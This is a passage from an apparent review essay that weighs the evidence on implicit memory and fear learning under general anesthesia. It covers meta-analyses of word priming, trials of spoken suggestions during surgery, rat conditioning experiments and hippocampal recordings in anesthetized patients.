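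Merikle and Daneman also concluded that patients remember specific information for up to about 36 hours, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Indirect tests found practically nothing after 12 hours, so the claim depends on five studies that used direct tests at 12 to 36 hours. Two of them produced the whole effect: the Rotterdam study, which Merikle coauthored, with a correlation of .21, and a 1983 study of 53 patients by Millar and Watkinson, with a correlation of .39. The other three ranged from −.09 to .03. Recalculated without the Rotterdam study, the average falls to about .10 and is no longer significant. Fu, Sleurink and colleagues (2021), in *Perception of auditory stimuli during general anesthesia*, classed Millar and Watkinson's result as nonsignificant.

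The upper limit of 36 hours is uncertain because it depends on which studies are included. Merikle and Daneman left out four studies of heart surgery because anesthesiologists generally keep these patients less deeply anesthetized. Three of the four included indirect tests more than 36 hours after surgery, with correlations of .31, .30 and .03. Adding them would double the average for indirect tests at that delay, from .06 to .12, and make it statistically significant. Fu and colleagues describe a later study with a similar result, in which researchers played pairs of words to 25 patients having heart surgery. When tested three to six days afterwards, 23 of the patients did better on the pairs they had heard.

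It was reasonable to exclude heart patients from an analysis of memory formed while unconscious, since some of them may have been awake. The heart studies are still relevant here because patients who wake during surgery and forget it can also keep implicit memories. These studies suggest that some such memories last for days.

Merikle and Daneman suspected that memory traces persist after tests stop detecting them, because people remember better when their surroundings and bodily state resemble those in which they learned. A patient tested in the recovery room is surrounded by hospital sounds and smells and still has some of the drugs in her system, but a patient tested days later may have neither cue. If this is right, a trace that seemed to have vanished might be detectable again when the patient returns for another operation, so that would be a good time to test her.

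Their other reason is that the words had no personal meaning for the patients. Lists of common nouns are easily forgotten, but something personal and alarming might be remembered for weeks. That's plausible, though their evidence was Levinson's staged crisis, which had no control group.

They also assumed that the patients had been unconscious throughout, because many thousands of surgical patients report no awareness. The forearm studies make this a weak argument.

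### Counting groups instead of patients

The 2021 review by Linassi and colleagues is larger, with 61 studies and 3,906 patients. They divided the patients into 119 cohorts, each a group that had received the same anesthetic treatment within a study. Researchers had reported implicit memory in 43 of the cohorts (36%).

The 36% is the share of cohorts with a positive result, so it doesn't measure how many patients formed implicit memories or how much they remembered. Each cohort counts once, whether it had ten patients or a hundred. The average cohort had only about 33 people, so many of the 76 negative cohorts may have been too small to detect a weak effect. On the other hand, researchers are more likely to publish positive results. If anesthetized patients never formed memories, and every study had been published, we would expect about six false positives among the 119 cohorts. The actual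 43 positives are hard to explain by chance alone.

Fu and colleagues' review shows how misleading such counts can be. It included 53 trials with 4,200 patients, all randomized and with patients, staff and assessors blinded. Of the 17 trials that tested implicit memory with priming or similar learning tests, seven (41%) found it. Four of those seven had played patients a story and later asked what a keyword from it brought to mind. Three of these four, all by one team, count as positive even though only 1 of 40, 3 of 54 and 8 of 127 patients responded with something from the story, a total of 12 of 221 (about 5%).

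### Who is more likely to remember

Linassi and colleagues also compared cohorts to see what made memory more or less likely. Memory appeared in 7 of the 30 cohorts whose patients had taken a benzodiazepine before the operation (odds of 7 to 23) and in 34 of the 86 whose patients had not (odds of 34 to 52). Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.47. A ratio below 1 means that memory was less common with the drug, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 1.20, so the drug might make no difference. When Linassi and colleagues left out sedation and looked only at general anesthesia, the ratio was 0.35, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.93, which is borderline.

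Some further evidence suggests that benzodiazepines matter. Fu and colleagues found that none of their positive studies had given patients a benzodiazepine beforehand. They also point to two studies that used the same anesthetic, an opioid with nitrous oxide. The 1992 study gave no premedication and found memory, with a correlation of .48 in Merikle and Daneman's list. The 1995 study added midazolam and found none (−.08). But the two reviews draw on many of the same experiments, so they aren't independent evidence. A third study tested midazolam directly by randomly assigning 48 patients to receive either it or saline, but neither group remembered anything, so the study couldn't show whether midazolam blocks memory.

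Patients' health seemed to matter too. Anesthesiologists grade patients on a scale where I and II mean healthy or mildly ill, and III and IV mean severely ill. Memory appeared in 10 of the 17 cohorts that included patients graded III or IV, compared with 23 of the 79 that included only I and II (odds ratio 3.48). This is probably because a weak heart tolerates less anesthetic, so sicker patients receive lighter anesthesia. That would also explain the results from heart surgery.

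The most striking comparison was with deep sedation, in which patients breathe for themselves but don't respond to prodding or shaking. Only 1 of 16 sedated cohorts showed memory, against 42 of 103 under general anesthesia, an odds ratio of 0.10. It would be a mistake to conclude that sedation blocks memory better than anesthesia does, because the two groups differed in almost everything else:

| | Deep sedation | General anesthesia |
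|---|---|---|
| Cohorts showing memory | 6% | 41% |
| Received a muscle relaxant | 0% | 94% |
| Received opioids | 12.5% | 87% |
| Heard the words during surgical stimulation | 25% | 88% |

Most of the sedated patients were not being operated on while the words played. Surgery might strengthen memory through stress hormones, as Deeprose and colleagues proposed, or it might briefly wake people. Muscle relaxants could also matter, because a patient who can't move can't show that the anesthetic is too light. A peer reviewer of Linassi and colleagues' article suggested another explanation, that putting a tube in the airway is itself a very strong stimulus.

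The reviewers also asked for an analysis that considered the variables together and for a correction for the number of comparisons. These were good requests, because the main table in the published article has 20 comparisons, each of a single variable, and you'd expect one to reach significance by chance. Only two did, those for patients' health and for sedation, and neither would be significant after the standard, rather strict correction.

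Memory appeared in similar proportions of cohorts tested more than 24 hours after surgery (12 of 32, or 38%) and cohorts tested sooner (31 of 85, or 36%). Merikle and Daneman's averages, however, show a steep decline over the same period. Their averages are the better guide because counting cohorts is a poor way to detect a shrinking effect, but they come from different patients at different delays rather than from repeated tests of the same patients. Memory for neutral words probably lasts for some hours after surgery and weakens within a day or so. How much remains after that, and in whom, is unclear.

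### Spoken suggestions and recovery

Completing MOT as *motard* does a patient no good or harm, so trials of therapeutic suggestions are more relevant to welfare. Patients under anesthesia hear that they are safe and will recover comfortably, while a comparison group hears nothing or something neutral. If patients who heard the suggestions remember nothing but hurt less afterwards than the comparison group, something they can't report has changed how they feel.

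The early results were mostly disappointing. Merikle and Daneman pooled 14 studies of 1,092 patients and found that suggestions had no significant effect on how long people stayed in the hospital (*r* = .06). Length of stay is a blunt measure because it depends on hospital routine as well as how the patient feels. The amount of morphine patients give themselves by pressing a button is a more sensitive measure. Its average correlation with suggestions was .20 and statistically significant, but this came from only four studies of 234 patients, and ten more studies averaging zero would have made it nonsignificant.

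Later reviews weren't much more encouraging. Rosendahl and colleagues pooled 32 randomized trials in 2016 and found essentially no effect on pain and a small effect on medication use. Fu and colleagues found no significant effect on pain, opioid use or length of stay.

Researchers have also tried to change patients' behavior with messages played under anesthesia. In a 1994 trial, patients who heard a message about smoking were more likely to have stopped or cut down four weeks later. Another team ran a similar trial with 363 patients in 1996 and found no difference. After six months, 8% had quit, about the rate expected without any message.

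### The German trial

The strongest evidence for suggestions comes from *Effect of therapeutic suggestions during general anaesthesia on postoperative pain* (2020), a trial at five German hospitals. Nowak, Zech and colleagues randomly assigned 400 patients having operations of one to three hours to hear either a recording or a blank tape through earphones, and analyzed 385 of them. The recording alternated 20 minutes of speech over background music with 10 minutes of silence throughout the operation. The speech was about safety, comfort and the competence of the staff. It avoided negative words, even in phrases like "no pain," and included some indirect suggestions, such as remarks that the patient looked to be doing well. Anesthetists aimed for a reading of 40 to 60 on a monitor of anesthetic depth.

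Afterwards, patients received an opioid only if they rated their pain at 3 or more out of 10. This matters because generous painkillers can hide a difference in pain, and haphazard ones can create a false difference in drug use. The results over the first 24 hours were:

| | Suggestions and music | Blank tape |
|---|---|---|
| Median opioid dose (as morphine) | 4.0 mg | 5.3 mg |
| Needed any opioid | 63% | 80% |
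| Median worst pain, out of 10 | 4 | 5 |

The groups differed by 0.36 standard deviations in opioid dose (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.56) and by 0.45 in worst pain. Both effects are modest, and the average reduction of 2.8 mg of morphine is small. But about one patient in six avoided opioids they would otherwise have needed, a benefit patients would notice. The groups already differed on arrival in the recovery room, before anyone had received an opioid there. None of the patients remembered the earphones or the recording, and none could tell whether they had heard a recording.

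There are several reasons to doubt that the words caused this. If they did, the trial is the best demonstration so far that unreported input during anesthesia can change later welfare.

The main one is the music. The comparison group heard silence, so the trial can't separate the words from the music behind them, as Nowak and colleagues acknowledge. Fu and colleagues, who finished their search two months before the trial appeared, had pooled trials of each separately:

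| Played under anesthesia | Reduction in pain | Reduction in opioid use |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.84 (3 trials, 226 patients) | 0.29 (5 trials, 336 patients) |
| Suggestions | −0.03 (4 trials, 202 patients) | 0.12, not significant (5 trials, 372 patients) |
| Suggestions with music, German trial | 0.45 | 0.36 |

All figures are in standard deviations, and the first two for pain refer to about 24 hours after surgery. On these figures, music alone could account for the whole effect in the German trial. The pooled music trials were small, though, and 0.84 is suspiciously large. *Proposed Physiological and Neurobiological Mechanisms of Music's Effect*, a review covering people and animals, reports that music helps anesthetized patients less than conscious ones. Nowak and colleagues reply that seven of the earlier suggestion trials had also used background music, and that those trials as a whole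 had shown no reduction in pain. A third group that heard only the music would have been much more convincing than either argument. The recording may also have drowned out upsetting talk in the operating room, which a blank tape would not do.

Some patients may also have been conscious for part of the intervention. When the anesthetist turned off the anesthetic gas at the end of surgery, a different recording began, meant to prepare patients for waking, and it played until shortly before the breathing tube came out. So every patient in the suggestion group heard some of the words while the anesthetic was wearing off. *Touching the unconscious in the unconscious*, a later review, describes the intervention as taking place strictly during anesthesia, but the last few minutes don't clearly fit that description. Nowak and colleagues argue that the effect was too widespread for awareness to explain,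 since so few patients ever recall being awake. But patients don't recall most episodes of consciousness, and these episodes are presumably most likely when patients are about to wake.

Other concerns are smaller. Eleven patients dropped out of the suggestion group and four out of the other, and the researchers had no postoperative data on them. The anesthetists used players marked A and B, so any staff member who learned which one played the suggestions would have known the group of every later patient. This might have influenced the nurses who gave opioids at three of the hospitals, though the effect also appeared where patients controlled the dose themselves. Ernil Hansen and Nina Zech, who wrote and recorded the text, also helped run and analyze the trial. Hansen sits on the scientific board of a German society for clinical hypnosis, according to the biography under his article *Soothing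 words and music during surgery might reduce postoperative pain* (2020). These concerns make replication by a team with no stake in hypnosis more valuable, though they don't show that the result is wrong.

The effect was also larger than in earlier trials, where it averaged 0.16 for medication and 0.04 for pain. Nowak and colleagues credit a better text and stricter rules for giving painkillers. Tracy (2021), *Therapeutic Suggestions During General Anesthesia Reduce Postoperative Pain and Opioid Use*, reports that an accompanying editorial suggested tightly controlled conditions might explain the larger effect. If so, ordinary hospitals might see less benefit. A follow-up, *Therapeutic Suggestions During General Anesthesia Reduce Postoperative Nausea and Vomiting*, reports a benefit for nausea too, but it is a post hoc analysis that appears to use the same patients, so it doesn't count as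 a replication.

### Memory or a calmer operation

Even if the recording did reduce pain, patients may not have remembered what they heard, consciously or unconsciously. Fu and colleagues suggest that music works by reducing the body's stress response during surgery. A patient with lower stress hormones might wake in less pain without having formed any memory of the words or music. Nowak and colleagues likewise say the suggestions might have changed how pain developed during the operation rather than how patients felt about it later. The trial followed patients for only a day, which isn't long enough to distinguish a lasting memory from the aftereffects of a calmer operation.

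Researchers could tell them apart by playing suggestions that can work only if the patient retains what was said, such as an instruction to make a particular movement during a later interview. Two teams have done this. One found in 1985 that patients made the movement more often, and the other found in 1991 that they didn't.

### From soothing words to harmful ones

Nowak and colleagues advise surgeons to watch what they say, reasoning that if kind words help, careless ones may hurt. The advice is sensible and has no downside, but the trials don't show that such harm occurs. Almost all of the evidence concerns pleasant input, because researchers can't ethically play frightening messages to half their patients to see whether the messages harm them.

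Fu and colleagues give a reason to think that lasting harm is uncommon. If implicit memories formed as often as the studies suggest and tended to cause distress, hospitals would be full of distressed patients after surgery, and they aren't. This is a fair argument against the idea that ordinary operating-room noise often does serious damage. But it is weaker than it sounds, because the "relatively high rate" they refer to is a proportion of studies, not of patients. It also doesn't rule out rare harm. If one patient in several thousand heard something terrifying and was worse off for years without knowing why, a trial of a few hundred people probably wouldn't detect it, and neither would surgeons observing patients on the ward.

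## Experiments on fear learning under anesthesia

Researchers can't ethically frighten anesthetized patients to see whether it harms them, but they do give electric shocks to anesthetized rats. Most of these experiments use aversive conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond defensively to a neutral cue that was paired with something unpleasant. While the rat is anesthetized, the experimenter plays a tone and shocks its feet. A day or more later, when the rat is awake, the experimenter plays the tone without the shock. If the rat has learned to fear the tone, it freezes, stopping all movement except breathing.

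A shock can leave a rat jumpy about any sudden noise, so freezing at a tone doesn't prove that the rat connected the tone with the shock. Careful experiments therefore include unpaired controls, which are rats that get the same tones and shocks at separate times. If rats that got the tone and shock together freeze more than the controls, they have probably learned that the tone predicts the shock.

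Researchers also test for fear in other ways. In inhibitory avoidance, a rat gets a shock when it enters one compartment of a box, and the experimenter later measures how long it stays out. In fear-potentiated startle, the experimenter measures whether the cue makes the rat jump more than usual at a loud noise.

Samuel, Taub and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit aversive memory under anaesthesia in animal models*, consider conditioning a reliable model of implicit learning, and a useful one because human data are so scarce. They conclude from the animal studies that fear conditioning occurs under anesthesia, but that the drug, dose and context all affect how far an anesthetic suppresses it. Calling the memory implicit is partly an assumption, since rats can't report what they remember. Still, the shocks are plainly unpleasant to an awake rat, whereas people don't mind hearing a word like *motard*.

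### The epinephrine result

The best-known positive result dates from 1984, when Norman Weinberger, Paul Gold and Debra Sternberg tried to condition anesthetized rats to fear a cue. Only the rats given epinephrine (adrenaline) learned to fear it.

If anesthesia prevents fear learning partly by blunting the body's stress response, patients who have a strong enough stress response during surgery might still learn. But epinephrine may instead have lightened the anesthesia, so that only the rats that received it were alert enough to learn. Brief awakenings raise the same problem in the word experiments.

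Chen, Chao and colleagues, in *Epinephrine Enhanced Fear Conditioning under Pentobarbital or Dexmedetomidine Anesthesia in Rats*, a preprint, tried epinephrine with two drugs and several tests. The results depended heavily on the test:

| Test when awake | Drug during training | Effect of epinephrine |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Pentobarbital | None |
| Startle | Pentobarbital | Stronger fear, after either one training trial or five |
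| Startle | Dexmedetomidine, weak shock | Improved a poor memory |
| Startle | Dexmedetomidine, strong shock | None, but memory was already better |
| Avoidance | Dexmedetomidine, rats had explored the box while awake | Stronger avoidance |
| Avoidance | Dexmedetomidine, no earlier exploration | None |

Although epinephrine didn't make the rats freeze more, one dose of it made them learn faster when the researchers trained them again. Psychologists call this "savings," and an ordinary test would miss this kind of memory trace. By analogy, a patient might seem calm after an operation but develop a fear more easily when something else goes wrong.

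The comparison of weak and strong shocks suggests that extra epinephrine isn't always necessary for learning under anesthesia. Under dexmedetomidine, rats remembered a 1.25 milliamp shock better than a 0.63 milliamp one, and epinephrine improved only their memory of the weaker shock. In a master's thesis, *Neural mechanism of conditioned taste aversion learning under dexmedetomidine-induced anesthesia in rats*, Cheng (2023) found something similar with nausea instead of pain. Lithium makes rats ill, and they later avoid a taste they associate with the illness. In anesthetized rats, more lithium produced a stronger aversion, and epinephrine strengthened the aversion when the lithium dose was low. Samuel, Kahana and colleagues (2021) report in *Neurons in the Nonhuman Primate Amygdala and Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex* that monkeys under ketamine or midazolam also learned without added epinephrine,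 forming an aversive memory in 26 of 59 sessions.

Chen and colleagues found that 1.0 mg/kg of epinephrine impaired startle learning over five trials in awake rats but improved it in rats under pentobarbital. This would make sense if memory is best at a moderate level of stress hormones and anesthesia lowers that level. A dose too high for an awake rat would then be about right for an anesthetized one. But all these experiments used injections, and it's unclear how closely an injection resembles the hormone release of a patient in surgery.

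The avoidance results are harder to apply to patients. Epinephrine helped only if the rats had explored the box while awake, so they may have needed to know the place before they could associate it with a shock. A patient usually sees the operating room for a few minutes before losing consciousness, which might or might not be enough.

### How much anesthetic prevents the learning

Anesthesiologists measure doses of inhaled anesthetics in units of MAC, or minimum alveolar concentration. At 1.0 MAC, half of patients or animals don't move in response to a painful stimulus such as an incision. Inhaled anesthetics generally impair learning and memory at a fraction of the concentration that prevents movement.

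The most careful dose study here is *Isoflurane Causes Anterograde but Not Retrograde* (2002), in which researchers in San Francisco trained 264 rats. Each rat breathed a steady concentration of isoflurane for half an hour before training. Some then heard a 30-second tone that ended with a two-second shock, once or three times. Others got the shocks without the tone, to teach them to fear the chamber itself.

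The next day, the researchers returned the second group to the same chamber and watched for freezing. They tested the first group in a chamber of a different shape, in another room, with red light and a pine scent, so that fear of the original chamber wouldn't be mistaken for fear of the tone. The person who scored the videotapes didn't know which treatment each rat had received.

Rats that had breathed more isoflurane during training froze less. Isoflurane suppressed fear of the chamber at lower concentrations than fear of the tone, and suppressed learning from one shock more easily than learning from three. At 0.12 MAC, rats that had received a single shock already had a weaker fear of the chamber. At 0.50 MAC, the rats were so limp and unresponsive that the researchers had to move the bars of the floor closer together to stop the rats' feet from slipping through. Even these rats had a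 weakened but detectable fear of the tone after three pairings of the tone with a shock.

The study had no unpaired controls, so some of the freezing might have been a reaction to any loud noise rather than to the tone's link with the shock. But the rats hardly froze before the tone began, which rules out general immobility. The anesthetized rats also received stronger shocks than the unanesthetized ones (3 milliamps instead of 2), which would tend to produce more learning. Isoflurane may therefore suppress fear learning somewhat more than it appeared to in this study.

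The hippocampus may explain the difference between tone and place. Both kinds of fear need the amygdala, but fear of a place also needs the hippocampus, which links the features of a setting. Anesthetics seem to affect the hippocampus strongly. *Septal and Hippocampal Neurons Contribute to Auditory Relay and Fear Conditioning* reports that in mice, pentobarbital silences hippocampal neurons that respond to bursts of noise when the animal is awake. If people are similar, a lightly anesthetized patient would be more likely to learn to fear a particular sound than the operating room.

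These findings on isoflurane probably apply to other anesthetic gases. *Relative amnesic potency of five inhalational anesthetics follows the Meyer-Overton rule* compared five gases by training rats to stay in a safe compartment for 100 seconds and testing them a day later. As its title indicates, the gases' power to cause amnesia followed a long-known pattern, in which anesthetics that dissolve more readily in oil are more potent. The isoflurane findings may not apply to injected drugs.

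### A severe stressor and a later shock

Fear of a tone is a narrow kind of harm, whereas someone with PTSD may react badly to many things unrelated to the original event. *Isoflurane suppresses stress-enhanced fear learning in a rodent model* tests something closer to PTSD. Rats first received 15 shocks in one place and later a single shock in another. Rats that were awake for the 15 shocks became much more afraid of the second place than rats that had received only the single shock.

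Isoflurane at 0.2% during the 15 shocks didn't prevent this change, but 0.4% or more suppressed it. Rats given 0.40 MAC during the shocks were still protected when tested 90 days later. When the stressor was three times as intense, protecting the rats took more isoflurane, though no more than 0.67 MAC. Nitrous oxide worked at a similar fraction of its own MAC.

This is reassuring about patients who receive a full dose of anesthetic gas, but less so about those who don't, because the dose that protects an animal depends on how bad the experience is. A concentration that blocks learning from one mild shock might not be enough for a long and painful operation. The rats also received no muscle relaxant, so the experiment doesn't include the paralysis that patients who wake during surgery find so frightening.

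Samuel and colleagues note that very low doses of some anesthetics can even strengthen aversive memory, and other researchers have looked for this effect in rats at about 0.1 MAC. Surgical patients pass through such concentrations as a gas wears off, when some still have a breathing tube in place. It is unknown whether this strengthens unpleasant memories in people, and other drugs are usually still present.

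A rat that does not freeze may still have learned something, since some fears return only when the animal is under the drug again. Experimenters who test only awake animals would miss these fears.

### Drugs given after the event

An anesthesiologist who notices a patient waking will usually deepen the anesthesia. This should end the experience but might not remove a fear that has already formed. Researchers call loss of memory for events before a drug is given *retrograde* amnesia, and loss of memory for events afterward *anterograde* amnesia.

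The San Francisco researchers tested this directly. Immediately after training, they either stopped the isoflurane, kept it constant in some groups, or raised it to 1.0 MAC for an hour. After training with a single shock, the chamber reached 1.0 MAC in about 36 seconds on average. Raising the dose did not significantly change how much the rats froze the next day. Some rats received one tone and shock with no anesthetic and then spent five hours at 1.0 MAC. They froze 59% of the time, compared with 67% for those that had an hour of isoflurane and 69% for those that had none.

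With eight rats in most groups, the experiment could have missed a partial loss of memory. In one nearly significant result, rats that had received one shock in the chamber at 0.12 MAC seemed to fear the chamber less if the researchers raised the dose afterwards (p = 0.06). The researchers then trained more rats to double the size of the groups, and the p-value rose to 0.09. The study of severe stress likewise found that isoflurane worked when rats breathed it during the 15 shocks but not when they breathed it afterwards. Deepening the anesthetic is still the right response to a waking patient, but this evidence suggests that it comes too late to undo much of what the patient has learned.

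Older experiments had more hopeful results. *Isoflurane Causes Anterograde but Not Retrograde* cites studies in which ether, halothane or propofol after training did make rodents forget. In most of those studies, what happened to an animal depended on its own behavior, such as whether it stepped into a dangerous compartment. The brain may store such memories in a way that is easier to disrupt than a simple link between a tone and a shock. The animals might also have learned something from the smell of ether that interfered with the earlier memory.

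Propofol has since given the opposite result, even in an avoidance task. Hauer and colleagues reported in 2011 that rats given propofol just after training later avoided the site of the shock more strongly. They attributed this to the endocannabinoid system, natural signaling molecules that act on the same receptors as cannabis. So there is evidence that propofol given after a bad experience can weaken the memory, and also that it can strengthen it. The experiments differ in dose, timing and species, so it would be premature to change how doctors sedate people on the basis of either result. But it would also be unsafe to assume that sedating a frightened patient after the event protects them from remembering it.

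### The human evidence

Researchers have rarely tried to condition anesthetized people. Ghoneim and colleagues tried in 1992, measuring electrodermal responses, which are small changes in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating. These responses can reveal a reaction to a cue even when a person can't or doesn't report fear. The study found no evidence that patients could learn such a response during anesthesia.

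The null result fits the rat experiments fairly well. At ordinary surgical doses, an anesthetic should prevent most conditioning, especially if the unpleasant stimulus is mild, and human experiments are unlikely to include the strong shocks from which animals learn best. The result is therefore evidence against fear learning during a routine anesthetic, but only weak evidence about a patient who is too lightly anesthetized while a surgeon is cutting.

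Researchers can also use frightening or upsetting words without inflicting pain. Gidron and colleagues studied implicit learning of emotional words under anesthesia in 2002, and Linassi and colleagues included the experiment in their review. Emotional words suit this question better than neutral ones because the amygdala responds to emotional meaning. But learning a word such as "cancer" during surgery is very different from learning to be afraid. A patient might later complete a word stem with an unpleasant word only because she had heard it.

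An experiment shows that emotion matters only if upsetting words have a larger effect than matched neutral ones. To show harm, it must also find that patients who heard the upsetting words felt worse or avoided something afterwards.

### The amygdala and norepinephrine

The leading explanation for fear learning under anesthesia is that stress hormones strengthen memory through the amygdala, as Deeprose and colleagues proposed for memory of words. A painful stimulus also releases norepinephrine, a chemical closely related to epinephrine, in the brain. Norepinephrine acts on beta-adrenergic receptors in the amygdala, making it easier for the animal to learn that a cue is dangerous. An anesthetic that prevents conscious recall might leave enough of this circuit working for the animal to learn.

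Some of the steps have decent evidence. *Beta-Adrenergic Receptors in the Lateral Nucleus of the Amygdala* (Bush, Caparosa and colleagues, 2010) reports that these receptors contribute to acquiring a fear of a sound but not to consolidating it (stabilizing the memory afterwards). This would help explain why conditions during the event matter so much. *Characterization of the amplificatory effect of norepinephrine* reports that a shock in a separate place just before conditioning can enhance learning. If the same holds in surgery, an incision might strengthen a patient's memory of an alarming remark made a moment later, even though the two were unrelated.

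Epinephrine must work indirectly, because it hardly enters the brain. *Epinephrine Released During Traumatic Events May Strengthen Contextual Fear Memory* describes mice that lacked the enzyme for making epinephrine. Injecting epinephrine raised its level in their blood about sixtyfold but not detectably in the amygdala or hippocampus. The mice still froze more when they returned to the place where they had received shocks. Epinephrine might act by stimulating the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the body to the brain, or by releasing glucose from the liver. An injection of norepinephrine didn't have the same effect, perhaps because it has to act inside the brain.

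It is less clear how well the amygdala works under anesthesia. Linassi and colleagues cite evidence that sedative doses of propofol block the hippocampal response to emotionally arousing material in people but leave the amygdala's response intact. That would be worrying, because a patient could forget an event while the part of the brain that learns fear still reacted to it. But Alkire and colleagues reported in 2001 that damaging part of the amygdala prevents propofol from causing amnesia for avoidance learning in rats, which suggests that propofol interferes with memory partly by acting through the amygdala. The human evidence also comes from sedative doses, which are much smaller than anesthetic ones.

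### What light anesthesia and strong stimulation would predict

If this explanation is right, the danger is greatest when the anesthetic is light and the surgical stimulus is strong. The hypnotic would be too weak to stop learning, and the incision would supply the stress hormones. A muscle relaxant would add to the danger by preventing movement that could reveal the light anesthesia. These patients should form stronger memories of what they hear at painful moments than at quiet ones. Beta-blockers should reduce this difference, and so should a strong opioid, which dulls the body's response to the surgery.

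Linassi and colleagues point out that forehead sensors mostly pick up activity in the cortex and don't record from the amygdala. A depth monitor could therefore give a reading in the target range while the amygdala is active enough for learning. This argument is based on anatomy and doesn't show how often that happens.

The pooled word experiments offer some data on these predictions:

| Condition | Odds ratio for implicit memory | 95% confidence interval |
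|---|---|---|
| Words played during surgical stimulation | 2.53 | 0.87 to 7.37 |
| Muscle relaxant used | 3.02 | 0.95 to 9.62 |
| Light anesthetic regimen | 1.05 | 0.47 to 2.33 |
| Opioids used | 2.68 | 0.99 to 7.21 |

The first two ratios are in the predicted direction, though neither is statistically significant. Light anesthesia made almost no difference, which counts against the theory. But three of the reviewers judged how light the anesthesia was from each study's reported drugs and doses, and a regimen that seems adequate by that measure can be too light for a given patient at a given moment. They also analyzed surgical stimulation and light anesthesia separately, while the theory predicts that the combination matters most.

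If opioids blunt the stress response, the theory predicts that memory should be less common with them, but it was somewhat more common. Linassi and colleagues suggest that opioids allow anesthesiologists to use less hypnotic, and that low doses of weaker opioids such as fentanyl may not stop the release of stress hormones. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, because it could then fit either more or less memory under opioids. The studies also mostly used neutral words, which may not engage the amygdala the way a threat does.

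The animal experiments give a better reason for concern than these ratios do. Rats can learn to fear a sound while heavily sedated, and suppressing this learning takes more anesthetic when the stressor is stronger. But they learn much less as the dose approaches surgical levels, so the concern is mainly about patients who receive too little anesthetic for what is happening to them.

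## Recordings of brain activity under anesthesia

When a rat freezes at a tone played while it was under anesthesia, or a patient completes a word stem with a word presented during surgery, something in the brain must have changed. Electrodes and scanners can show some of the brain's activity during anesthesia, but these recordings can mislead because a brain may respond to an event without retaining any memory of it.

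Suppose a surgeon says "bleeding" several times during an operation. Four things might happen in the patient's brain:

| Step | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | Neurons respond to the word, and perhaps to its meaning | Activity that differs between "bleeding" and other words |
| Short-term adaptation | The response changes as the word recurs, but the change soon fades | A response that grows or shrinks during the recording |
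| Storage | Some change outlasts both the word and the drug | The same change hours or days later |
| Later influence | The stored change affects what the patient does, thinks or feels | A difference from similar patients who never heard the word |

A hidden memory trace exists only if the brain has stored something, and it can harm the patient later only if it also affects them. Most recordings from anesthetized people concern processing or short-term adaptation.

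It is not very surprising that the brain still processes some information under anesthesia. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026) reviews evidence that propofol leaves much local activity in place. Nearby neurons in the cortex still fire together, but only during parts of a slow wave, and distant regions coordinate poorly. Propofol weakens connections among frontal and parietal regions more than connections within low-level hearing and vision networks. So a neuron's response to a sound doesn't show that the patient consciously heard it.

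### Odd tones in the hippocampus

The most detailed human recordings come from a team at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus* (Katlowitz et al., *Nature*, May 2026) studied people having part of a temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. The surgeons first took out the outer part of the lobe, which gave them access to the hippocampus. They then paused for about 30 minutes, as the patients had agreed beforehand, and inserted a Neuropixels probe, a thin device with hundreds of recording sites that can pick up many individual neurons at once. According to Scientific American's *The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia*, the study included seven patients, all anesthetized mainly with propofol.

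Three patients heard a series of 300 short tones, separated by random gaps of at least a second. The series had 240 tones of one pitch and 60 "oddballs" of another. For two of the patients, the researchers made each pitch sometimes common and sometimes rare, because a neuron that responded more strongly to high notes might otherwise have seemed to be detecting oddballs.

The researchers then trained a computer program on the brain's responses to some of the tones and asked it to classify the rest. They gave it equal numbers of common and odd tones, so guessing would be right half the time. The median accuracies they reported to the journal's referees were:

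| Signal from the hippocampus | Which pitch was it? | Was it common or odd? |
|---|---|---|
| Firing of neurons | 65% | 51% |
| Average voltage after a tone | 65% | 52% |
| High gamma (fast rhythms, 70–150 Hz) | 72% | 53% |

The program could identify the pitch fairly well, but it was barely better than chance at telling odd tones from common ones. An earlier preprint by Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues (2025), *Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus*, covered only five patients and reported 52 to 56% accuracy for odd tones. One referee quoted the same range for the revised manuscript, and another pointed out that the effect was significant in only one of the two patients.

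Responses to odd and common tones grew more distinct over about 10 minutes. Sameer Sheth, who co-led the study, told Scientific American that the difference wasn't decodable in the first few minutes. As the responses diverged, the program became worse at identifying pitch. The team suggested that the hippocampus was shifting from representing each tone's pitch to representing whether the tone was unusual.

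The team first called this "learning," but the referees objected that the patients' anesthesia might have become lighter or deeper during the recording, or that the probe might have lost some neurons and picked up others. The neurons' responses to the tones might also have weakened with repetition, a simple form of adaptation that doesn't require the brain to learn a pattern. The anesthesiologists had kept BIS between 45 and 60, but the team had no access to the records that would show whether it changed. The team replied that they had recorded during a stable period hours after anesthesia began, and that adaptation usually acts over much shorter times than 10 minutes.

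They also changed "learning" to "plasticity" and "unconscious" to "anesthetized" in the title. One referee said "plasticity" didn't solve the problem, because the same alternative explanations remained. This seems right, since plasticity usually means a change in the connections or properties of neurons caused by activity, and the probe recorded only their output. A change in output may reflect altered connections, or only a temporary change in the signals reaching the hippocampus.

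The referees also worried that the test for a response might be too lenient, because about 70% of the hippocampal neurons seemed to respond to tones, whereas an earlier study of rats listening passively had found 1.7%. Average responses also seemed to begin slightly before the tones did. The team attributed this to their smoothing of the data, but a referee saw the same thing in unsmoothed voltage traces. By the last round of review, the referees said the team had addressed their concerns.

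The team found some support in a simulated neural network. They trained it only to tell two tones apart, changing which tone was more common during training, but it also came to represent whether a tone was odd. This shows that a fairly simple circuit could produce the effect without anything like conscious attention, though not that the hippocampus works in the same way.

Even if the change was real plasticity, nobody could have checked whether it lasted, because the surgeons afterward removed the hippocampal tissue they had recorded from, as the treatment required. Scientific American reports that the patients had no conscious memory of the sounds or stories, but mentions no test of implicit memory, such as word-stem completion. Any later test could have detected only what the rest of the brain had kept. The experiment is therefore evidence of processing, and perhaps of change over several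 minutes, but not of storage or later influence.

*Nature* corrected the article in June 2026, and an *Author Correction* (2026) followed in September, so the corrected version is the best source for exact figures.

### Words and their meanings

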